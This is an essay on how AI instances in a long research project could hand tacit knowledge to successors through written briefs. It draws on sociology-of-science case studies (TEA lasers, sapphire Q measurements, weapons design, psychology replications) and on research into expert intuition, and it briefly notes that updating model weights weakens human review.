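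The post also sketches a way to train the skill. An instance does a task and writes notes, then new instances attempt further tasks with access to those notes. The training rewards the combined result, minus a small penalty for length. Most of the further tasks resemble the first, but about one in ten is quite different, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The post's author has not tested this.

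The scheme needs a score for each task. That is easy to get when the task is to make a program pass its tests, but it may take months to learn whether a decision to spend two weeks on three strange results was right. Developers might avoid this delay by training on old projects whose outcomes they know. Otherwise, the training would improve notes about facts and procedures much faster than notes about judgment.

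The post gives a rough estimate of how quickly the short notes would fill the context window. Suppose an instance has a million-token window and reserves half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the notes would fill the other half in fifty days. A three-month project has about sixty working days, so the instance would run out of space near the end. The post treats this rate as a worst case, since most notes could just point to where the details are. It also predicts that a new model will arrive by then and condense the old one's notes.

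### When writer and reader are the same model

A person writing for a newcomer has to guess what the newcomer knows, but an AI instance writing for another instance of its own model has a reader that knows exactly what it knew when the project began. Both instances associate the same things with a technical term and make the same assumptions when a sentence is vague. The brief can leave out what a classifier is and how to check whether a difference is due to chance. It only needs to include what the first instance learned during the project.

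Developers keep adding to the knowledge that the writer and reader of a brief share. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use web browsers or make financial models in Excel. He considers this a sign that models are not close to learning as people do. This training also means that a brief doesn't have to explain web browsers.

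To benefit fully, the predecessor has to know which parts of its knowledge came from the project and which from training. *Prosaic Continual Learning* considers this a hard problem for current models. But before the predecessor ends, it can test its draft brief by showing it to a fresh instance and asking that instance to judge some old anomalies. A human researcher can't do this, because she can't try out her handover document on herself as she was three months ago. Wherever the fresh instance goes wrong, the brief needs another sentence or example.

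However, the instances also share their mistakes. If training has inclined a model to care more about clusters of errors than about isolated ones, every instance in the chain will have the same inclination. None is likely to notice it in a predecessor's brief, though a human newcomer from another field might. The writer and reader may also stop being the same model partway through a project, when the developer releases a new one. The new model will probably know more, but it may interpret a vague sentence differently.

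### How much the brief must hold

Information theory makes "only what was learned has to cross" more precise. If a reader gives a statement probability *p* before reading it, the shortest code that conveys it takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question at even odds takes one bit, a statement the reader thinks is 95% likely takes 0.07 bits, and one she thinks is 5% likely takes 4.3 bits. The description length of a project's lessons is the number of bits needed to convey them to a particular reader, given what that reader can already infer.

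In an example with invented numbers, a predecessor has met 40 types of anomaly and judged each one "pursue" or "ignore". If its successor would have a 50% chance of guessing each verdict correctly, the verdicts take 40 bits, and the brief can record them in a line of 40 letters, one per verdict. If the successor would get 36 right unaided and knows there are four exceptions, the brief only has to identify those four. There are 91,390 ways to choose four items from 40, so this takes log₂ 91,390, or about 16.5 bits.

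The successor can use the verdicts only if it can tell which type a new result belongs to. For some types, the predecessor can write a one-sentence rule, such as "The question asks for a date." But when it can sort anomalies correctly and can't say how, it has to attach examples and let the successor work out the rules.

Suppose that for each of the 40 types the successor can think of a million possible rules, all equally plausible. Picking the right rule takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, so all 40 types take about 800 bits. An example labelled with its type supplies at most log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, so the brief needs at least 150 examples. At 300 tokens each, they take up 45,000 tokens, while the verdicts fit on a single line. Examples from ordinary work overlap, so the true number could be several times larger.

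A million-token window has room for this. A human reviewer, who can manage five pages at each handover, would face more than a hundred.

How many examples the successor needs depends heavily on which rules it already finds plausible. The invented researcher could attach her three strange answers and the eight about dates, each marked as one she would or wouldn't pursue. Eleven yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible rules. That might be enough if the successor's training has already narrowed the possibilities to about that many, but it can't be if a million rules still look equally good to it. No number of examples will help if the successor can't think of the right rule, which is one way to put Byrnes's objection.

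Description length also doesn't measure the effort of working out what a description implies. The axioms of linear algebra fit on a page, and a reader with unlimited time could derive the rest of the subject from them. A successor with one working day is better off with a longer brief that spells out some of the consequences.

### Putting the lessons into the weights

Instead of writing a better brief, developers could train the model further on the record of a run, so that the next instance starts with the lessons already in its weights. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argues that such training could come to resemble the way people learn on the job, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own success and need more examples to learn from, but he regards both as differences of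 degree.

New training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Transformer reports that researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" over 35 years ago in tiny models and that it still affects large ones. A common workaround is to leave the original weights unchanged and add a small set of new ones, called an adapter. This works for small updates but not for large changes of skill. More ambitious designs, such as Google's Titans, include a memory module that updates its own weights when the input is surprising. The largest Titans model in the published experiments had 760 million weights, a tiny fraction of what leading models are thought to have.

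Separate weights are also expensive to run. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a person using a private version of a model might pay over a hundred times more per request for computing, because the hardware is efficient only when thousands of requests share the same weights. A laboratory with thousands of instances on one project could avoid most of that cost by having them share weights.

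Weight updates also weaken human oversight. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI systems assume the model doesn't change. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted by Transformer, warns that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. If a brief includes the line "ignore false alarms about dates", a reviewer can read it, disagree and delete it. In the weights, the same lesson is many small changes to numbers, and the reviewer would mostly have to infer it from the model's behavior. Notes may lose some of this advantage if developers train models to keep them short, since such training could make them too dense for people to read easily, according to *Prosaic Continual Learning*. Developers can remove an adapter that has learned something harmful, but they also lose everything else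 it learned.

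## Case studies of scientists working from written accounts

Around 1970, several physics laboratories were in a position similar to that of Patel's imaginary queue of saxophone students. They wanted to build a new kind of laser, and journals had published articles about it. They could easily tell when they had succeeded, because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Harry Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Collins, who much later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, began his career by studying how these laboratories learned to build the laser.

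### Building a laser from journal articles

The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric") produces a powerful infrared beam from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. The builder must pass an even electrical discharge through the gas, but at that pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in early 1968 and announced it two years later, after a period of official secrecy. The equipment cost £2,000 at most, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

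For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins identified seven British laboratories in the summer of 1971 that had built or were building the TEA laser. He asked each laboratory to name others, then checked the list against a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country, a set of grant applications and a citation search. None of these turned up a laboratory he had missed. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

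Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or someone had moved between the two laboratories. The first attempt after a visit often failed, and they had to go back. Two people told Collins they had tried without success to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

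Two details explain some of the trouble. The first is inductance, a circuit's resistance to sudden changes in current. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which builders at the time thought insignificant. The physicist noticed this only because of his earlier experience. In the Physics Today interview, Collins said instead that the inductance of the leads mattered. People who had seen a working laser copied the metal frame that held a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Collins was recalling events from fifty years earlier and may have blurred some details. In both versions, though, a builder could get the arrangement right without knowing that it mattered,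 and so would have had no reason to mention it in an article.

The second detail concerns the electrodes. One source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that the metal had to match the curve very closely. A laboratory that tried to machine them that precisely found it impossible. But another British laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly, with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation between the British laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

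The written account seemed to require more precisely shaped electrodes than the experiment needed. A sentence saying that rough shapes were good enough would have solved the problem, but the source laboratory may not have known this if it had never tried rough ones. Briefs for AI research can easily go wrong in the same way. If a brief gives a training setting as 0.0003, the successor can't tell whether the experiment needs that exact value or whether it was the first one the predecessor tried.

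The study is weaker evidence against written accounts than it first appears, because the early articles were meant to establish who had built the laser first, not to help others build one. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that published information is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". In 2021 Collins remembered the journals as having "very good information", but in 1974 he had written that the publications seemed to have no significant information content. The earlier judgment is probably better, since he made it while the interviews were fresh. The British laboratories also competed with one another, and some protected themselves by answering a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. A predecessor writing a brief for its own project has no rival to withhold information from.

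A fairer test was just beginning as Collins wrote. A new article gave scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool, and an American university laboratory had set out to follow it. Its members first phoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins doesn't report whether the laser worked. Even this unusually full account left its readers with a question, but the authors could answer it in words over the telephone.

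The builders didn't understand their own lasers well either. One had four conflicting theories of how his worked. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work or find out why, and gave up. The writer of a brief can't pass on an explanation they don't have. Collins also admits that the case suits his argument unusually well, because the field was too new for anyone to have learned its tricks as a student and because many of those tricks were visible in the hardware.

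### Measuring how long a crystal rings

Collins's second case is a better test of what a written account can convey. The quality factor, or Q, of a sapphire crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for detecting gravitational waves. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Several Western laboratories had tried to match these values, but until the summer of 1999 none had measured more than about 50 million, according to Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001).

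To measure the Q of sapphire, an experimenter hangs a small cylinder of it in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is. Hardly anything makes it look higher by accident, so a good experimenter spends most of her effort finding and removing losses.

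In the summer of 1998, members of a group at Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks testing it with twenty different suspensions but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week the group measured a Q of over 100 million. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result, so the high Q didn't depend on using a Russian crystal. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

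The Glasgow physicists said they learned patience from Checkhov more than anything else. They had been inclined to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value, but he would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed it.

He also did his early runs roughly. The Glasgow group pumped air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each measurement. Checkhov halved that time and accepted a poorer vacuum, because he could still learn most of what he needed and save the best vacuum for the final run. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread too, so the thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. These changes made runs quicker or less likely to fail, so he could do more of them.

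The third lesson was about grease. The thread sticks and slips if there is too little grease between it and the crystal, and the crystal wobbles if there is too much. One Glasgow researcher told Collins that he judged the amount by the band of grease a thread left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose. This worked well for some people in Glasgow and not at all for others, and the researchers there began recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on which thread.

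Some of this was already in print. A book by the Russian group, published in English in 1985, recommended a fatty film such as pork fat where the thread touches the crystal. It also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins notes that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. The book's readers had the information but couldn't tell how much grease to use, or that the drawing should be taken literally.

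The visits clearly helped, but they also brought weeks of extra work, and Collins has no comparable group that worked as hard without a visitor. Personal contact wasn't indispensable either. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using a tungsten wire. Collins's own article describes most of what the visits taught, including the poorer vacuum, the short thread and two ways of greasing it. Giving that article to a laboratory whose staff had never met the Russians would be a good experiment. He couldn't say precisely how much grease to use or how carefully to clamp the thread, both of which are part of work done by hand.

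Patience, on the other hand, is easy to recommend in a brief: "Keep changing small things for several days before you believe a low score." It is harder to know when the advice applies. It was right for sapphire because mistakes there nearly always lower the result, whereas mistakes in AI research can just as easily raise it. A successor that kept adjusting things until the score was high could end up with something like the invented researcher's classifier, which had learned to detect length.

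The Glasgow group could be patient because they trusted the Russian results. They became convinced within days of arriving in Moscow, without seeing a single high measurement, because of the care they saw in the work. They stayed convinced even after learning that they had spent three weeks on the wrong crystal. Collins remarks that a sequence like this would almost count as disproof if the claim were about the paranormal. Their trust turned out to be justified, but they would have spent just as many months on a false result from an equally careful and likeable colleague, and we can't tell from one success how often that happens. An AI successor can't spend a week in the laboratory forming such an impression, but it can often rerun its predecessor's program and check whether it gets the reported number, which is more reliable.

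### Five reasons why knowledge stays unsaid

Collins used the sapphire case to sort tacit knowledge into five kinds. He calls knowledge tacit if scientists can pass it on through personal contact but haven't put it, or can't put it, into formulas, diagrams or words.

1. **Concealed knowledge.** The experimenter keeps a trick to herself, or the journal has no room for it. The laser builders who answered only what visitors asked were concealing knowledge.

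2. **Mismatched salience.** Any difficult experiment has countless features that might matter. The teller doesn't know what the listener needs to hear, and the listener doesn't know what to ask. The Glasgow group wouldn't have thought to ask how good a vacuum Checkhov used in his early runs, and he had no reason to think that this was news.

3. **Ostensive knowledge.** Someone has to point to the thing, demonstrate it or let the learner feel it. The right amount of grease is an example.

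4. **Unrecognized knowledge.** The experimenter does something that matters to the result without knowing that it matters. A visitor may pick up the habit, and neither of them notices. This seems to be what happened when visitors copied the frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

5. **Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge.** People form acceptable sentences in their native language without knowing how they do it. Collins thinks hardly any of this kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the same scientific language.

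The kinds overlap, and Collins places the grease in three of them. The first four correspond roughly to what he later called relational tacit knowledge, but they are still worth separating because each calls for a different remedy.

Concealment is less of a problem in a chain of instances, at least when the instances are trying to help, and the chain's files have room for as much detail as anyone wants to record. The writer can convey ostensive knowledge by attaching the thing itself when it is text, as the invented researcher can with her three strange answers.

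Mismatched salience looks harder. Even between instances of one model, the predecessor may take for granted what it learned during the project, as Checkhov took short threads for granted. Testing a draft brief on a fresh instance would help here too, particularly if the predecessor watches the fresh instance try to repeat a result. Collins says mismatched salience resolves itself when two experimenters watch each other work, and two instances could watch each other through their logs.

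Writers cannot deliberately include knowledge in a brief if they do not realize they have it. The invented researcher, for example, does not recognize that she always reads the raw answers before she looks at the average. If an AI instance had the same habit, its trace would show it, and someone who compared traces from good and bad runs might notice the difference. In the laser laboratories, people could pick up an unnoticed habit only by being in the room. Comparing traces requires several runs with known outcomes, because a single trace contains thousands of actions and nothing in it marks the few that mattered.

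### Stating how hard a result was

Published papers seldom mention how often an experiment failed before it worked. Collins proposes that authors report how many attempts the first success took and how many a success takes now. In his sample wording, a group needed 17 months and about 165 day-long runs to get its result. It now succeeds on most new samples after about seven runs of about two hours each, with a range of one to 13 runs. Collins calls this a "second order measure of skill". Other scientists can use it to judge how long to keep trying, though not to learn how to do the experiment.

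Without either figure, a newcomer who has failed thirty times in a row cannot tell whether that is a lot. A rough calculation can assume that runs succeed or fail independently. If her chance of success on each run were one in seven, like the experienced group's, she would see thirty straight failures only about 1% of the time (6/7 to the power of 30), so she should suspect that she is doing something differently. If her chance were one in 165, like the group's when it started, she would see them about 83% of the time and could conclude almost nothing. Real newcomers are presumably somewhere in between and improve as they go.

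A long project teaches judgment, including how long to persist, and in this case two numbers can record much of that knowledge. They would be easy to collect in AI research, where a program can count the attempts. A chain of instances especially needs them, because an instance that sees one day of the work can't remember that the last success took eleven days. Without a count, it may well drop the approach after an afternoon of failed attempts.

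Similar figures would help in describing failed approaches. The invented researcher can write that she tried fourteen times to train her classifier on the model's first two layers and failed each time. She should add that she varied only the amount of data, because those failures are weak evidence about whether a different change would work.

Collins's measure assumes that somebody has already succeeded. A physicist whose laboratory regularly tried to build helium–neon lasers for staff projects told Collins that nobody would believe such a laser could work without already knowing that it did, because lining it up takes so much patience. He wondered how the inventor had ever managed it. Researchers seeking a new result, unlike those repeating one, don't know that it can be done, and neither do most instances that take over an unfinished project. The predecessor can report how many attempts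 have failed, but deciding whether another is worth making still takes judgment.

### Judgment among weapons designers

Much of the skill in the laser and sapphire laboratories was manual. Nuclear weapons design depends more on judgment about calculations, but MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is crucial there too. They conclude that if design work stopped and the last designers had nobody to teach, the weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, have been uninvented. Anyone who started again would be partly reinventing them instead of copying.

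Mackenzie and Spinardi also summarized their research in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Designers at the two American laboratories they visited used computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast.

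The designers knew what the programs could do, so their view deserves some weight, but their jobs depended on their judgment being necessary, and nobody had tried doing without them. The historical evidence is also hard to interpret. Soviet scientists had a spy's detailed description of the first American design and still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original had taken. But producing the material in a country devastated by war took a massive effort, and the dates don't show how much of the delay came from missing skill.

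McNamara (2002), an anthropologist who studied Los Alamos after the Cold War, describes in *Representing Time* how new designers there acquired their judgment. They learned by taking part in complete rounds of designing, building and testing. By the end of the Cold War, each round could take from six months to five years. The rounds stopped in 1992, when the United States suspended nuclear tests. The laboratory turned to simulations, smaller experiments and the records of old tests, but in McNamara's account it had lost its main way of passing knowledge to new members.

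Her account doesn't show that documents could never have been enough. But if people acquire judgment by taking part in whole rounds, better writing alone won't solve the problem for a chain of short-lived instances. The instance that decides to pursue a lead has usually ended before anyone knows whether the decision was right, so a different instance sees the outcome. A brief could at least include each decision with the reasons given at the time, and the outcome could be added later. Kuhn's example of physics students suggests that reading such a record would teach less than making the decision and then finding out.

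### Replication in psychology

*Replication after Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2026) compares Collins's findings with present-day attempts to repeat psychology experiments. These experiments are closer to AI work than building lasers is, because they require little manual skill and often consist of instructions, computer tasks and data analysis. Psychologists have also tried hard to improve their written accounts since many well-known results failed to replicate in the early 2010s.

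Brenninkmeijer and colleagues followed 16 replication projects in the Netherlands, interviewed the leader of each and about twenty other researchers, and observed six of the experiments. Many researchers initially expected to follow the original procedure like a recipe. One thought she would only have to transfer the tasks to a newer version of the software. They then found the texts less clear than they had seemed. One researcher said she read something different every time she went back to the original protocol. Many had to contact the original authors.

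The most relevant case for AI research is a replication that used a brain scanner. The researcher said her team could not have repeated the *analysis* without talking to the original paper's authors. She thought the paper had reported its methods well, but that it was very hard to write down all the details. Analysing scanner data is mostly computer work, so a lack of manual skill can't explain why the team needed help. Another researcher managed one laboratory's part in several large replications. Their protocols were written for other laboratories to follow, but he still needed video calls with the people who had written them.

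Because these are interviews, they don't show how often a written account was sufficient, but they show fairly clearly what kind of knowledge was missing. The authors supplied much of it by email or in conversation, so it could be put into words. It had been left out because of mismatched salience, since nobody had known beforehand what the reader would need to be told. This is encouraging for writing better briefs, but less so for a successor whose predecessor has already ended, because the psychologists filled the gaps by asking questions.

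Some of the knowledge did need demonstration. One assistant had to learn to be "strict and cold" to put participants under stress, which she did by copying her supervisor and practising. Another had to get a feeling for an eye tracker. Such skills matter when a person faces a participant, and an instance that runs code has no obvious equivalent. Method sections also leave out more ordinary habits. In *Informal Laboratory Practices in Psychology*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and Rietzschel made what they call a first attempt to study these unwritten practices systematically.

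Some statistical evidence suggests that missing expertise affects results. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* reanalyzes a large psychology replication project whose members had rated beforehand how much expertise each study required. For studies that required moderate expertise or more, the replication effects were mostly close to zero, with a few medium or large ones. Studies that required little or no expertise did not show this pattern, although the original effects in the two groups had similar distributions. The replicators may have done something importantly different without realizing it, even though many original authors had helped with the designs. Alternatively, the original findings may have been false more often in the studies that required more expertise. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the paper describes its analysis as preliminary.

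The Dutch researchers ran into the same ambiguity, and many tried to deal with it by writing down in advance what would count as a successful replication. One team debated whether to require a success rate of at least 50% or 75% and chose 75%, partly because reviewers might find 50% too lenient. In a study run in several laboratories, the original result met the agreed criteria in most of them but not all. Some members of the team then felt the criteria had been too strict or incomplete, because participants had behaved so similarly everywhere. One said the results strongly favoured the original study, while another insisted on following what they had registered. Although they agreed about the data and had chosen the criteria together, they argued for a long time about how to word the conclusion.

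## Psychological studies of what expert intuition is and when it is reliable

Nobody knows whether the Dutch replicators who felt their experiment had worked were right, or whether the invented researcher's feeling about her three strange scores was right. A brief that passes on a bad hunch can do more harm than one that leaves it out. Psychologists have studied what such feelings consist of and when they are correct. Much of their evidence comes from people whose decisions are easier to score than a researcher's, especially chess players.

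### Remembering chess positions

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon published experiments in which chess players saw a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Masters did this far better than weaker players. When the pieces stood on random squares, most of the masters' advantage disappeared, so they can't simply have had better memories. Chase and Simon also had players copy a position that stayed in view, and analysed which pieces the players grouped together. A master used larger groups. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* says that other researchers have replicated this several times and that it is beyond doubt.

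*Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* summarizes their explanation. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. An item may be a single piece for a beginner, but for a master it is a chunk, a group of pieces he has seen often enough to store in long-term memory. Seven chunks of three pieces would cover 21 pieces, most of a typical test position. A random board contains few groups a master knows, so he has to remember most pieces one by one.

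Later studies have corrected the result for random boards. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples with 903 participants and found that experts keep a moderate advantage even on random material. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or about 0.29 after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. For programmers recalling shuffled lines of code, it was 0.36. The advantage fits the theory of chunks, since a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance on any random board. It fits less well with the idea that experts remember a position only through its overall plan, because shuffling the pieces destroys the plan.

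Chunks also help players choose moves, because some chunks are linked in memory to the kinds of move that tend to work. In an experiment in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, experts looked more at the pieces relevant to the best move than intermediate players did, and the difference appeared within the first five places they looked. Simon concluded that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

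If Simon is right that an expert's intuition is a large store of patterns, we can very roughly estimate its size. Chase and Simon thought a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about 10,000 hours to learn them, which is five to ten patterns an hour. At that rate, a researcher who works 480 hours in three months would learn 2,400 to 4,800 patterns. Writing them down at 20 tokens each would take 48,000 to 96,000 tokens. That would fit in a successor's context window, but a human reviewer wouldn't have time to check it.

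A harder problem is that the researcher can't name what she recognizes in her three answers, whereas a chess pattern, once identified, can be written down because the pieces and squares have names. She would have to attach the answers as examples, like Kuhn's exemplars.

Recognition is also rather narrow. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes an experiment in which players did much better in positions from openings they specialized in than in positions from others. The gap was about one standard deviation of chess skill, enough to reduce a grandmaster to master level. If research works similarly, the general skill a successor gets from training won't fully replace familiarity with this particular classifier.

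### Firefighters who consider one option

Klein found something similar in the 1980s, when he and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies choose what to do at a fire. A commander usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected commanders to have time to compare two. The situation reminded him of fires he had seen or imagined, and a plausible action came to mind. He pictured himself carrying it out and changed the plan if he foresaw a problem. If he couldn't fix the problem, he went on to the next most plausible action. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making.

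According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers have since found the same pattern in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations. But researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. Their studies are therefore better evidence of how respected people decide than of how often those people are right.

In Klein's model, an expert recognizes a situation, which brings an action to mind, and then checks that action deliberately. An AI successor has plenty of time to check and can do it in writing, but it is more likely to lack the initial idea of what to do. A brief might therefore help by listing what the predecessor would try first in each common situation, even where she can't fully justify it.

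Kahneman and Klein add that genuine experts notice when a situation fits no pattern they know. The invented researcher's remark that the three false alarms "don't look like mistakes" may be an example, since she has seen many of the classifier's mistakes over three months and these three don't resemble the rest. If so, her successor needs to see the ordinary mistakes as well as the strange ones.

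### Conditions for trusting a hunch

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong, while Klein admired experts and tried to learn from them. They worked together for several years expecting to disagree, but ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what will happen next or with what an action will lead to.
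- The expert has had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

Kahneman and Klein would trust an experienced fire commander's sense that a burning building is about to collapse, because the building probably gives some warning and the commander has seen many fires. They would not trust a trader's sense that a share price is about to rise, because the price offers no such cues. Traders would already have acted on any public sign of a rise.

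Kahneman and Klein don't count an expert's confidence as evidence that a judgment is right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling just as sure.

Scientists have a mixed record. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found real expertise among physicists, mathematicians and astronomers but not among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists or intelligence analysts. But an expert may be good at some parts of a job and bad at others. Kahneman and Amos Tversky once asked experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many participants various experiments needed. When they relied on intuition, they made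 mistakes they could have avoided by applying rules they certainly knew.

It therefore makes more sense to ask about particular judgments than about researchers in general. The table below applies the feedback condition to four common judgments in AI research.

| Judgment | When the researcher learns whether she was right | How clear the answer is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This program has a bug | Within minutes or hours | Usually clear |
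| This dip in the curve is noise | Within hours or days, if she repeats the run | Fairly clear |
| This anomaly deserves two weeks | After weeks if she pursues it, otherwise probably never | Often unclear |
| This lead is dead | Only if somebody tries it again | Usually there is no answer |

A researcher can learn to judge bugs and noise reliably, but she has much less opportunity to learn to judge dead leads, because a lead she drops produces nothing whether or not it was good. The lack of results may even make her more confident in her judgment. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He would examine the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, infecting the patient and making his prediction come true. A researcher who abandons a good lead similarly helps cause the failure she predicted.

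A laboratory could get the missing feedback by retrying a few dead leads at random. Suppose one in five would succeed on a second attempt. If the laboratory retries ten, it has about an 89% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.8^10). Few researchers would choose to do this, but a laboratory with many AI instances could assign some of them to it. It would then have some idea of how far to trust the word "dead" in its briefs.

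A short-lived instance gets hardly any feedback of this kind, so its hunches about an idea's long-term promise must come from training. Whether training teaches models to judge research ideas well needs to be tested separately.

### A formula that beats the person it imitates

Kahneman and Klein also describe an experiment that bears on whether judgment can be written down. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported on 29 clinicians who had judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that weighted the scales to predict the clinician's verdicts. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people, unlike formulas, may judge the same case differently on different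 days.

This seriously challenges the view that judgment can't be put into a brief. The eleven weights fit on one line, and nobody had to ask the clinicians how they decided. A predecessor who has sorted hundreds of odd results could leave behind a similar formula, even if she couldn't explain her choices.

The method needs many similar cases, though, and somebody has to know which features to measure. Goldberg had 861 patients and a standard test. The invented researcher has 20 false alarms and only three examples of the kind that interests her. People also do poorly at the clinicians' task, so the formulas had a low standard to beat. Being consistent helps a lot in fields with few good cues. A formula would miss something that an expert notices but nobody has thought to measure.

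### How laboratories treat unexpected results

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States to see how scientists reason while they work. He recorded their weekly meetings, where researchers presented new results and colleagues questioned them, and interviewed the presenters before and after.

In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 meetings from three laboratories. The scientists in the meetings reported 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223, slightly more than half, contradicted their predictions. They usually suspected a fault in the method at first, such as the wrong incubation temperature. They followed up 154 of the 223, and the unexpected result appeared again in 84 cases. When it did, they were much more willing to change their theories.

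| | Unexpected results | Blamed on the method | Explained by theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First appearance | 223 | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
| After it came back | 84 | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

The researchers' initial caution seems reasonable. They said in interviews that experiments often go wrong for technical reasons, and 70 of the 154 follow-ups didn't reproduce the surprising result. But the figures don't show which explanations were correct. A faulty method can produce the same wrong result twice, and nobody knows what happened to the theories later.

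A brief can convey much of this behaviour in one sentence that a language model can follow: "If a result surprises you, repeat it, and take it seriously if it comes back." The figures don't show how the researchers chose which 154 results to follow up, and that choice probably took more judgment than the rest.

Dunbar reports in *How scientists think* that researchers ignored an unexpected result if it came early in a project and contradicted only an auxiliary assumption, one they had made to get the experiment to work. If it contradicted a central assumption of the field, they paid attention even at an early stage. Late in a project, they paid attention to both kinds of result.

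This pattern also fits the invented researcher. She noticed the false alarms about dates in her second week and ignored them. She already had months of experience when the three strange scores appeared, and she wanted to pursue them. She may be right about both, but she may have treated them differently partly because of when she saw them. If her brief dates each verdict, her successor can see that nobody has reconsidered the one about the false alarms since her second week.

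Dunbar's own account is hard to reconcile with the later figures, in which researchers blamed the method 88% of the time. In four meetings at one laboratory, he counted 22 expected results, 18 unexpected ones and 30 from exploratory experiments with no prediction. The group had 176 exchanges about the unexpected results and only 23 about the expected ones, and he reports little attempt to explain the surprises away. The two analyses cover different sets of meetings and classify the reasoning differently. Researchers may also discuss a result at length while suspecting a technical fault. The larger sample is probably the better guide to what researchers think at first, and both analyses show that they don't simply ignore surprises.

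Trickett, Schunn and Trafton looked for the same behaviour outside group meetings. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, they recorded two astronomers working together for 53 minutes and a physicist working alone for 15. Anomalies made up about a third of what the astronomers remarked on and nearly half of what the physicist remarked on. All three scientists mentioned anomalies again three to four times as often as expected features. This agrees with Dunbar's findings, but three people are too few to say much about scientists in general.

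Fugelsang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the caution in an experiment with 32 participants, who judged from a series of cases whether a pill caused happiness. At first, participants gave less weight to strong data if they had read that the pill had no plausible way of working. After 40 cases, this effect was no longer statistically significant, but with so few participants, it may only have become too small to detect.

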